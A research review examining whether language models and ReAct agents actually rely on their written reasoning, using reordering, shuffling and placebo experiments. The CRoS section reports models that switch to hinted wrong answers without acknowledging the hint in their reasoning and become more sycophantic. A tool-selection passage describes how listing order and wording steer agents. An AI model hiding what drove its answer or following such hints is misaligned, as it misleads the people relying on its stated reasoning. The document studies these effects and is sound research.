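Opus is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an agent ignores its thoughts if reordering them barely affects its performance. It completed 34 of 60 tasks with ordinary thoughts, 30 with reordered thoughts and 18 with placebo thoughts. Chance could easily explain the drop of four tasks but is unlikely to explain the drop of sixteen. With failure rate as the loss, Fisher and colleagues' ratio is about 1.15 for reordered thoughts and 1.6 for placebo thoughts. These results are what we would expect if Opus used the content of its thoughts but not their order.

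Some of the Opus result may reflect harm from the placebo thoughts, since Opus completed 18 tasks with them and 26 with no thoughts. Telling a model to take a deep breath before every few commands may make it perform worse. That would still count as reliance, because the text would have changed what the agent did. Opus was also told to start with the action and add nothing, so it may have written few thoughts of its own. In that case, the demonstrated thoughts must have affected its commands directly.

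GPT-4-0613 is a different kind of counterexample. An agent that ignores its thoughts should do about as well with them as without them, but GPT-4-0613 did 43 points better without them, which suggests that the thoughts hurt its performance. The description "the agent doesn't use its reasoning" therefore fits GPT-4-0613 only if it means that the reasoning doesn't help, rather than that it makes no difference.

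Whether relying on reasoning helps an agent depends on the quality of that reasoning. A robotics experiment shows this more clearly than the AlfWorld scores can. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot in simulated tasks and writes out its reasoning before it moves. The researchers swapped one object's name for another, either in the instruction or in the reasoning, and found that the robot relied on its reasoning in both cases. When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. When the instruction was correct, putting the wrong object in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points.

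The limit of 49 lines could also explain GPT-4-0613's loss, because thoughts count towards it and so could lower success without influencing any decision. This probably explains some failures, such as the pencil episode. But the fuller exemplar has four thoughts, which would leave 45 lines for a chore that takes twelve commands in the demonstration. The limit could explain most of the 43-point loss only if GPT-4-0613 wrote far more thoughts than its exemplars showed. The paper doesn't report how many it wrote.

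Another edit makes the simple version of this explanation less likely. It kept the thoughts but shortened the demonstrated search to the fewest commands possible, and GPT-4-0613 completed 53.3% of the tasks, twice its ordinary ReAct score. So the thoughts in the exemplars weren't enough to cause the whole loss. Perhaps an agent that copies a short, direct episode also stops to think less often, in which case the line limit would still matter.

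The content of the thoughts may also have had little to do with the harm. With placebo thoughts, GPT-4-0613 scored 36.6%, still about half its Act-only score. That figure is identical to the older GPT-4's, so it may be a copying error. If it is right, any kind of thought hurt this model's performance, possibly because switching between prose and commands led it to write commands that the game couldn't parse. The model's success would then depend much more on whether a trace was present than on the reasoning in it.

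GPT-3.5-Turbo provides the strongest evidence that an agent ignores its reasoning. Reordering, replacing and removing its thoughts each changed its score by less than seven points. However, when Bhambri and colleagues merged the thoughts into one plan at the start, it scored 46.6%, 12 points above its Act-only score. The line limit can't explain that gain, because the Act-only agent uses no lines for thoughts. Merging the thoughts also put GPT-3.5-Instruct 18 points above its Act-only score. Both models apparently benefited from a demonstrated trace when it came in one piece before the search began.

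In the table, reordering and placebos lowered success for the two models that ordinary thoughts had helped and raised it for the two that ordinary thoughts had hurt. We would expect this if all four models used the content of their thoughts, because disrupting that content should reduce its effect, whether good or bad. But chance could produce the same pattern, because all three columns depend on the same ReAct score. If a model happened to do unusually well with ordinary thoughts, the thoughts would look useful and every edit to them would look harmful. Chance could explain the small changes under Order, but the large changes for Opus and GPT-4-0613 are hard to explain this way.

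### The dispute over shuffled words

Language researchers had a similar argument about word order a few years earlier. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on sentences shuffled so that no word kept its original position. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on normal examples of each test task. It scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a model trained on normal text, and was within five points even on PAWS, a test designed to require word order.

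Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models succeed largely because they learn which words occur together. They also acknowledged that doing well on the tests might not require much knowledge of word order, or that the models might learn what they need about it during fine-tuning.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They first checked whether the shuffled-text model lacked information about word order. They used a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in the original sentence, given only the model's internal representations of those words. The classifier was right about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on normal text and 50%, or chance, for a model with no information about position.

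Sinha and colleagues' shuffling left some of the original order intact. They shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that the model reads, so the pieces of a long word stayed in order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance. The "Now" and "Next" left in the Order exemplar also give away some of the original order, and do so more obviously.

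Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tests. On two of them, the shuffled-text model lost only 1.75 points on average, much as before. On a group of tests that depend more on context, it lost 8.1 points. In one example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the model has to work out who "he" is. Both men are equally likely to explain things, so only the word order shows which one did. Two of the largest losses came on tests whose makers had filtered out questions that a model could answer from word associations.

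The reply didn't overturn the original finding. The loss of 8.1 points was less than half of what a model with no information about position lost on the same tests, which was almost 20 points. But the reply did show that the models weren't insensitive to word order in general, and that their apparent insensitivity was partly due to the tests and the shuffling method.

Chen and colleagues later tested redundancy as an explanation. They gave an ordinary RoBERTa model scrambled sentences and compared its answers with those it gave for the originals. To measure how easily the original sentence *s* could be recovered from its scrambled version *t*, they used

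pmi(*s*; *t*) = log₂ [*q*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)],

where *q* is the probability that their reordering model assigns to the original given the scrambled words, and *p* is the probability of the original without that help. When the order was easier to recover, RoBERTa's answers were more likely to stay the same. The estimated effect was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67, so the overall evidence is suggestive and not decisive. Tasks also differed a great deal. Scrambling hardly affected judgements of whether a film review was positive, but on a test of whether one statement follows from another, consistency fell to near chance when the order was hard to recover.

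*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found much the same insensitivity on a word-analogy test. It lists three possible explanations: the task doesn't need word order, the model doesn't rely on it much, or the shuffling doesn't destroy the order that matters. It says none of these has been widely validated.

All three explanations could apply to the Order edit, and AlfWorld makes the first especially plausible. The game enforces much of the order of a chore, since an agent can't take an apple that it hasn't found or put down one that it isn't holding. Even where the game would allow the wrong order, such as putting a dirty knife on the countertop before cleaning it, the task description specifies a clean knife. An agent could therefore depend on its thoughts to know what to look for and where, but get the order of the steps from the game, the goal or the demonstrated commands.

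## What happens when reasoning steps are shuffled outside agent tasks?

Shuffling a model's reasoning often changes its accuracy very little, even when the model can't answer without that reasoning. The evidence comes from maths, science and coding questions, where a model usually reasons once and then answers. Results on these questions are easier to interpret than results on AlfWorld because no game enforces the order of the steps and a researcher can shuffle the generated trace directly.

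### Two early results

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, the usual method for such questions. The examples in the prompt show worked reasoning before each answer, and the model then writes its own reasoning before answering a new question. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, this raised the score of Google's LaMDA 137B from 6.5% to 14.3%.

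To test whether reasoning only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA give its reasoning after its answer. It scored 6.1%, about the same as with no reasoning. The effect was clearer in another task, where the model had to work out whether a coin that started heads up was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA was right 99.6% of the time when it reasoned first, 50.2% when it reasoned after answering and 49.0% when it didn't reason.

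Moving the reasoning after the answer is a better test of whether the model uses it than shuffling, because later text can't affect an answer the model has already written. Shuffled reasoning still comes before the answer, so the model can use all of it. When the answer comes first, the exemplars still contain every worked step, but the model has to answer before writing any steps of its own. If LaMDA had still scored 14.3% in this order, its own reasoning could not have caused the gain. Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain, since replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave 6.4%.

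In a small experiment reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a short prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. With a long commercial prompt that included the same reasoning instructions but also told the model to "Lead with specifics", it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In one reply, the model answered "Walk" and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash. The two prompts differ in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of answering before reasoning.

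Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, kept the reasoning before the answer but made it invalid or shuffled its parts. In one of their worked examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. An invalid version reads smoothly but makes no sense: the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. A shuffled version moves the numbers and phrases around and begins, "After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 pieces left in total."

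The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 800 GSM8K problems for two OpenAI models and for Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM.

| Reasoning in the exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Shuffled | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |

For the two OpenAI models, shuffling lowered scores far more than invalid reasoning did. Wang and colleagues concluded that relevance to the question and correct order matter much more than validity. However, they shuffled pieces of sentences rather than whole steps, which made many of the sentences false and so changed the content of the reasoning as well as its order. Shuffling only the numbers lowered text-davinci-002's score to 35.8%, and shuffling only the wording lowered it to 25.8%.

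They also read some of the models' output, which helps explain the losses. When they shuffled only the wording of the exemplars, the disorder carried over and made 14 of 20 generated traces incoherent. Readers can't make the same check for the ReAct agents under Order.

By contrast, shuffling the exemplars made no difference to the score of Flan-PaLM, which its developers had trained on arithmetic problems with worked reasoning. Its traces contained 71.7% of the correct intermediate numbers with shuffled exemplars and 72.2% with ordinary ones, so it apparently kept reasoning normally regardless of the exemplars' order. Yet it scored 42 points higher with reasoning than without. If a researcher had only shuffled the exemplars, Flan-PaLM would have seemed not to use its reasoning. Some ReAct agents could also be using their reasoning despite appearing not to, since the Order edit changed only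 their exemplars.

### Shuffling the model's own reasoning

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, avoided this problem by shuffling the generated trace. They had three open-weight models reason through each question as usual and saved the traces. They then gave each model the question again with its own trace, either intact or altered, and made it answer immediately.

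The questions came from three benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a maths competition with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers collected ten traces for each of these problems. CodeElo asks for programs that solve competitive programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

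| Benchmark | Model | Original trace | Lines shuffled | No trace |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 4.0 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 35.9 |
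| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 47.0 |

On AIME, shuffling the lines of the reasoning trace had almost no effect on the models' scores, even though the models depended on the trace for nearly every correct answer. Unchanged performance after shuffling therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its trace. OLMo's score stayed at 78.0% when the lines were shuffled, which alone would be consistent with ignoring the trace, but it scored zero without a trace.

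On CodeElo, by contrast, shuffling lines lowered OLMo's score by 9.6 points, GPT-OSS's by 6.9 and DeepSeek's by 2.5. The standard error of each score is at most 2.5 points, so noise isn't a plausible explanation for OLMo's loss and probably doesn't explain GPT-OSS's either. Yet the abstract gives the loss from shuffling lines as less than 0.5 percentage points, and the introduction extends this to all three models and all three kinds of task.

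One likely reason is that an AIME answer is a single number, while a program has many lines that must be in the right order. If the trace contains a draft of the program, shuffling the lines breaks up the draft. Scrambling the words within each line, while keeping the lines in order, cut OLMo's CodeElo score to 3.9% but its AIME score only to 72.0%. This fits the explanation, though DeepSeek's CodeElo score did not drop under the same edit.

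The most extreme AIME result came from scrambling the words across the whole trace. DeepSeek still scored 89.7%, OLMo 77.7% and GPT-OSS 62.2%. Nobody could follow a mathematical argument in that form, and it seems unlikely that the models did. They probably found the answer among the scrambled words. One trace printed in the paper states its answer, 70, seven times, in phrases such as "Thus answer 70," and scrambling the words leaves all seven copies intact.

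Models' tolerance for shuffling doesn't seem to come from training them to reason. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning scored 78.7% on AIME with shuffled lines, compared with 78.3% with the lines in order.

### When order starts to matter

If repeated information protects a trace against shuffling, removing some of that information should make order matter more. Chen and colleagues ran experiments that test this, using GPT-OSS on AIME. They hid the prose by replacing every letter in the trace with a black square, which left the digits and symbols. They hid the answer by replacing every copy of it with black squares. In some runs they also left out the question.

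| What they hid or left out | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | −0.4 |
| Answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | −2.0 |
| Question | 89.3 | 91.3 | +2.0 |
| Question and answer | 63.7 | 65.7 | +2.0 |
| Prose | 96.0 | 90.6 | −5.4 |
| Prose and answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | −16.3 |
| Question and prose | 92.8 | 54.0 | −38.8 |
| Question, prose and answer | 18.8 | 3.6 | −15.2 |

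When the prose and the answer were hidden, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 51.8%. So the model must have been able to use the order of the lines, even though shuffling an ordinary trace hardly affected its accuracy.

The effect of shuffling appears to depend mostly on whether the prose is kept. Shuffling changed scores by at most two points in the four conditions that kept the prose, and lowered them by 5 to 39 points in the four that hid it. A phrase such as "Thus the required sum is" shows what a number is for, wherever the line appears. Without such phrases, the position of the line may be the best clue to the number's purpose.

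The prose is redundant only while the order or the question is still there to make up for it. Hiding the prose alone didn't lower accuracy, so Chen and colleagues call it redundant. With the question also missing, hiding the prose still didn't lower accuracy if the lines were in order, but it lowered accuracy by 37 points if they were shuffled. The paper's suggestion that models treat a trace as an almost unordered set of constraints is therefore too strong. The pattern is clear, though these results come from one model on one benchmark.

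Adding wrong answers also showed a small effect of order. The researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times for every copy of the correct answer. GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed at 91.3% with the lines in order, so the model wasn't just choosing the most frequent answer. With the lines shuffled, the same insertion lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.3%.

Smaller models may tolerate shuffling because they mostly copy the last number before the answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found this pattern in three models with one to three billion parameters on GSM8K. Shuffling all the steps lowered their accuracy, but keeping the answer step at the end, with the others still shuffled, recovered 99% of the loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% for Llama-3.2-1B.

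Liu then took problems that the models had solved and replaced the answer in the trace with a wrong number. Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.6%, although the steps leading to the answer were still correct. When Liu instead cut the trace off just before the answer, Qwen got 39.9% right. It could finish some of the problems from the earlier steps, but it usually didn't when it had a number to copy.

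These small models relied heavily on the trace but very little on the reasoning in it, so a drop in performance after deleting a trace doesn't show that a model follows the argument. Copying can't fully explain the results for larger models, since GPT-OSS still got 73.3% right with every copy of the answer hidden. Liu also found that models with seven to eight billion parameters were better at rejecting a wrong final number, and that shuffling hurt performance much more on tasks other than arithmetic.

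### Re-derivation and the two answer modes

Scores without a trace depend on how the researcher asks for the answer. Chen and colleagues used two modes. In retrieval mode, which produced the results above, they added a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" after the trace, so the model had to answer immediately. In free generation mode, the model could keep writing for up to 5,000 tokens, so it could work out the answer afresh (re-derivation) when the trace was missing or damaged.

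With the original trace, the two modes gave almost the same scores. Without it, they differed enormously:

| Benchmark and model | Free, with trace | Free, no trace | Retrieval, with trace | Retrieval, no trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME, OLMo | 78.0 | 28.3 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek | 88.0 | 46.3 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo, OLMo | 55.2 | 49.0 | 55.9 | 7.6 |

Removing the reasoning trace lowered OLMo's score on CodeElo by only 6 points when the model could write freely, but by 48 points when it had to answer at once. In free generation, OLMo could replace the missing reasoning with new reasoning. The small loss therefore shows that OLMo could manage without that particular trace, not that it ignores the trace when it has one.

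Retrieval mode shows only what a model does when it has nothing but the trace to rely on. In ordinary use, the same model might check the trace or ignore parts of it. Chen and colleagues report the shuffled scores only in retrieval mode, so their results don't show how often a model would repair a shuffled trace if allowed to.

A ReAct agent's setting is closer to free generation, since the agent can always write another thought. If an experimenter damages or removes some of its reasoning, the agent may work out the same plan again. An unchanged success rate could then mean that the agent recovered, even if it would normally have followed the original reasoning.

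### Writing reasoning in order

Chen and colleagues shuffled the traces only after the models had finished reasoning, so the models wrote each line with the earlier lines available in their proper order. As they acknowledge, the experiment therefore tests how a model extracts an answer from a trace. It can't show whether the model could have produced the trace out of order.

Training experiments address that question more directly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Ordinary traces raised its average score on four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then trained separate copies on damaged traces. When they altered the steps, they left the final written solution intact.

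| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---:|
| No extra training | 56.7 |
| Ordinary traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Shuffling all the steps eliminated the benefit, but most of it remained when the traces contained wrong answers or mostly random digits. Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Their results support the second claim only up to a point, since replacing every digit at random cut the score to 2.7%, but they clearly show that order mattered for learning to reason.

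The contrast with the AIME results makes sense because a model reading a finished trace can search it for the answer, while a model learning to write a trace has to learn what should come next. Training on shuffled steps presumably teaches it to write steps that don't follow from the earlier ones.

Two reasoning steps can go in either order without breaking the logic if neither depends on the other. He, He and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* to create extra training data for logic problems. They had a model write out a solution and identify which steps used the results of earlier ones. They then reordered the steps, keeping each one after the steps it depended on.

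Adding these reordered solutions to the ordinary training data raised the average scores of three models by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Some of this gain could come from having more data, so the comparison with random shuffling is more informative. Adding randomly shuffled solutions instead led to lower scores in eight of nine comparisons on tests in the usual order. The largest loss was 7.6 points, on a version of the FOLIO benchmark with shuffled premises. FOLIO's solutions also had the tightest dependencies, with about half allowing less than a tenth of the possible orders.

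Shuffling the steps of a solution would be uninformative if the steps were mostly independent, much like reordering the list of places to search in the ReAct exemplars.

### Using sensitivity to shuffling as a measure of influence

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, treat a large effect from shuffling as a sign that the reasoning influences the answer, and they reward models for producing reasoning that shows this effect. Like Verma and colleagues, they chose reordering because it keeps the information in each step, unlike cutting a trace short or inserting errors.

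To score a response *r*, they take its trace *s* and its answer, and treat each line of the trace as a step. They make *M* shuffled versions, s̃⁽¹⁾ to s̃⁽ᴹ⁾, and compute

*F*(*r*) = ℓ(*s*) − (1/*M*) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃⁽ʲ⁾).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of the original answer after reading the question and the trace. For example, if the answer is one token with probability 0.8 after the original trace and 0.4 after each shuffled one, then *F* = ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 ≈ 0.69. A score near zero means that shuffling made little difference. The researchers used two shuffles per trace and required each to differ substantially from the original order, using Kendall's tau to measure how well the two orders agreed.

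This measure can detect changes that accuracy misses, such as a fall in the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. But it is based on the idea that shuffling a trace should make the answer less likely if the trace contributes to it, and the AIME results show that this doesn't always happen. If a trace states its answer seven times, the score could be near zero even when the model takes the answer straight from the trace. So although a large score can be evidence that the model relies on the trace, a small score isn't evidence against it.

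Even a large score needs careful interpretation, because the shuffled text may lower the probability of the answer just by being strange. Hooker and Mentch raised a similar concern about unrealistic combinations of inputs. Yu and colleagues also compute the score with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures how much the order of a trace matters to that copy, which may differ from how much it matters to the model that wrote the trace.

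The same asymmetry affects *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), which studies how to choose the best of several answers using a model's own confidence. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning hardly changed how often this method chose a correct answer. The paper concludes that confidence doesn't capture the causal structure of reasoning. That may well be right, but the shuffled text could also have contained enough cues for the confidence scores to remain useful.

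As a training reward, the CRoS score only has to distinguish between responses to the same question. The model writes eight responses, and each correct one gets 1 point. The correct responses are then ranked by *F*. The highest gets a further 0.3 points, the lowest loses 0.3, and the rest fall in between. Incorrect responses get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for order-sensitive reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. Ranking was essential, since using the raw scores as the reward gave an average accuracy of 34.5% across difficulty levels, below the 38.0% from rewarding correct answers alone.

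Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 46.8% with the CRoS reward, and to 41.8% with a reward for correct answers alone. The advantage of the CRoS reward may be modest, since in a larger test with 500 questions of each kind, the model scored 44.9% with it and 43.6% with the reward for correct answers alone.

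The researchers also tested whether the trained model's traces more often disclosed what had influenced its answers. They added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and selected cases where the model switched from the right answer to the hinted one. The trace acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases after CRoS training, compared with 20.2% for the original model and 18.8% after training on correct answers alone. Under a stricter count, where the trace had to mention the hint's source or the provided answer, the rates were 26.0%, 12.1% and 13.3%. This is indirect evidence that the reward strengthened the connection between the trace and the answer.

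However, the model also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to follow the hints. Its sycophancy rate rose from 10.6% to 21.8% after CRoS training, compared with 13.9% after training on correct answers alone. The model was more likely to admit to following a hint, but it followed hints so much more often that the cases it didn't admit may have increased too. If the sycophancy and acknowledgement rates apply to the same questions, these cases rose from roughly 8% to 14% of questions.

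It also refused 4.0% of a set of unsolvable problems, down from 11.3%, although it should have refused them. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more likely to carry a bad idea from the reasoning into the answer, and that this may be an unavoidable consequence of rewarding that reliance.

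## If models are sensitive to prompt order elsewhere, does that make indifference more telling?

The best argument for the original inference starts from the fact that language models often change their answers when someone rearranges the examples, facts or options in a prompt without changing its meaning. If models react to such trivial changes in text that they use, then they probably don't use a passage that someone can reorder without any effect. Bhambri and colleagues come close to this argument when they justify the Order edit by citing models' sensitivity to small changes in syntax.

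The argument affects one number in the earlier calculation, the 0.90 chance of seeing no change if the agent uses the content of its thoughts but not their order. If reordering usually disrupts a model's use of a text, that number should be lower. At 0.50, with the other numbers as before, unchanged performance would raise the probability of disuse from 0.30 to 0.48 instead of 0.36. So the argument is reasonable in principle, and its strength depends on how often reordering a text changes the success of a model that uses it. That frequency varies enormously, and rearrangements as mild as the Order edit don't seem to change success very often.

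### Why order can affect a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes each token using a mechanism called attention, which combines information from that token and earlier ones, but not later ones. It also encodes each token's position, so the same words in a different order produce different internal representations.

In the reversed thought "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3).", the model processes "the apple" before it has read which apple this is. In the usual order, it has already read "apple (3)". This difference can matter, but it doesn't have to, because the command to take the apple comes after both sentences and the model can draw on both when it writes the command.

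In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the dependence on earlier tokens in a small GPT-2 model. They trained it on chains of arithmetic such as "a=1+4, d=5-a, c=1+d" to give the value of the last variable without writing out any working. When they restricted each token's attention to the current step, the model could no longer solve the chains at all. When they also let tokens attend to the previous step's result, accuracy recovered rapidly.

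### The order of facts and premises

The best-known early studies found large effects. Lu and colleagues reported in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that the order of the solved examples in a prompt could make the difference between near state-of-the-art performance and random guessing. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that changing the order of a problem's premises could lower performance by more than 30%. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. These are the largest effects the researchers found, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical reordering.

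Later work suggests that the order of facts matters more when it conflicts with the order in which a solver needs them. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) selected maths problems whose facts appear in a different order from the reference solution. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each problem twice, once with the facts in the solution's order and once with that order reversed. Models then attempted each version up to 15 times.

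Putting a problem's facts in the order the solution uses them helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on every benchmark they attempted. Reversing that order usually hurt, but by less than matching it helped. GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH, a set of competition problems, did slightly better with the reversed facts than with the original problems. The share of problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right in most attempts barely depended on the order.

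GPT-3.5-Turbo is an especially useful case because it was also tested in the reordering study, where it completed just one more AlfWorld task under Order. Reversing the facts in the MATH problems didn't hurt its performance either, though it could hardly have solved them without using the facts. This weakens the argument that the model must be ignoring its demonstrated thoughts because it is sensitive to the order of facts in maths problems but not to the order of those thoughts. The facts in the original MATH problems already didn't follow the order of the solutions, so perhaps reversal had little left to disrupt. The same could be true of a ReAct exemplar if its thoughts were never in an especially helpful order.

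Stronger models also seem to follow the order they are given less closely. Zhou and colleagues wrote nonsense maths problems with invented words such as "plumbus" and recorded the order in which each model's answer discussed them. They measured flexibility as the edit distance between the problem's order and the answer's, divided by the length of the longer one. If a problem mentions A, B and C, and the answer discusses C, B and A, two of the three positions differ and the score is 2/3. Across twelve models, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with rankings for maths and coding. A correlation across so few models can't establish the reason for the link, but if better models are better at choosing their own order, indifference to the order of a prompt could be a sign of ability.

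### A model that needs every premise but not their order

The arithmetic experiments by Lin and colleagues are a counterexample to the argument from fragility. They trained a second GPT-2 model on the same kind of chains, but with the premises in random order. The table shows the percentage of three-step problems it solved, grouped by the number of steps that subtract a variable, as in "b=3-a".

| Order of premises in the test | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
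|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forward | 100 | 83 | 35 |
| Reverse | 100 | 73 | 15 |
| Random | 100 | 73 | 26 |

In the first column, order made no difference, although the model must have used the premises to get every answer right. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. To solve "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", a model can ignore the variables and combine the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The total is the same in any order, so reordering the premises doesn't change the answer. The shortcut fails for "b=3-a", because the minus sign reverses the sign of every number that went into *a*.

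Premise order starts to matter when the shortcut fails. With two subtracted variables, the model solved 35 of 100 problems in forward order and 15 of 100 in reverse. So order can affect a model's performance on harder problems even if it has no effect on the same model's performance on easy problems with the same kind of text.

Larger models showed a similar pattern when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables increased, regardless of the order of the premises. Changing the order of the premises had a much smaller effect than changing what they stated.

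An agent that takes only the object's name and likely locations from the thoughts in its demonstrations would be using a similar shortcut, and reversing the order of the sentences would not remove that information.

### Rearrangements within sentences

The Order edit moved sentences within a thought, so studies of small rearrangements match it more closely than studies of premises do. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on questions whose sentences they had rearranged. For example, they changed a statement that Abraham Maslow proposed an idea to begin with the idea and end with Maslow. Some changes also made a sentence passive, so they altered more than order.

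On MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, these changes lowered accuracy by 1.64 percentage points on average. The losses were similar across quite different models, at 1.8 points for GPT-5-mini, 1.9 for Qwen3-235B and 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AMEGA, a benchmark of clinical questions, most score differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and a few models scored slightly higher.

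A model normally has to read a question to answer it, yet rearranging the question's sentences typically lowered scores by less than two points. An effect that small would be undetectable in the reordering study, where a success rate of about 28% on 134 AlfWorld tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A loss of 1.64 points would be about two tasks. If rearranging a ReAct agent's thoughts has an effect similar to rearranging an exam question, we should expect little or no change in performance even when the agent uses every thought. This supports keeping the 0.90 in the calculation roughly unchanged.

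Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy much more, by 7.72 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. Some of the lost accuracy may come from damaged technical terms, since one of their printed examples changes "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Still, the claim that "models are sensitive to trivial changes" covers several kinds of change, and sensitivity to wording is weak evidence of sensitivity to order.

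Models can also get the meaning of scrambled text without working out its proper order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, OrderProbe, from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They scrambled each expression in all 23 possible ways and asked twelve models to restore it and explain what it meant. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. Reasoning first usually helped, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%.

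Kang and colleagues found that models often gave roughly correct explanations of expressions they had failed to restore. This fits the hypothesis that a model can use content without using its order. Individual characters seem to provide some of the meaning. Models restored 25% of the expressions in simplified Chinese, where single characters usually carry meaning, but only 6% in Korean, where single syllables carry less. The sentences in a ReAct thought carry far more meaning than a Chinese character, so they should be much easier for a model to interpret out of order. OrderProbe doesn't test whether scrambling a prompt makes a model worse at a task, so the comparison with agents is indirect.

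### Lists of tools

Some of the largest recent order effects come from agents choosing between tools. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between two tools with identical listings. Both models chose the first tool more often, by 72 percentage points, or about 86% to 14% if they always picked one of the two. But one of the models strongly favoured whichever tool came second when a listing praised a tool whose limit was too small for the request.

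Researchers now routinely plan for order effects. *BiasBusters* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models prefer tools near the start of a prompt, and its experiments repeat every query five times with the tool list rotated.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, separated the effect of a tool's position from the effect of its description. They gave five models sets of two, three or five tools that could do the same job, such as sending an email, and fitted the model

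Pr(tool *i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ).

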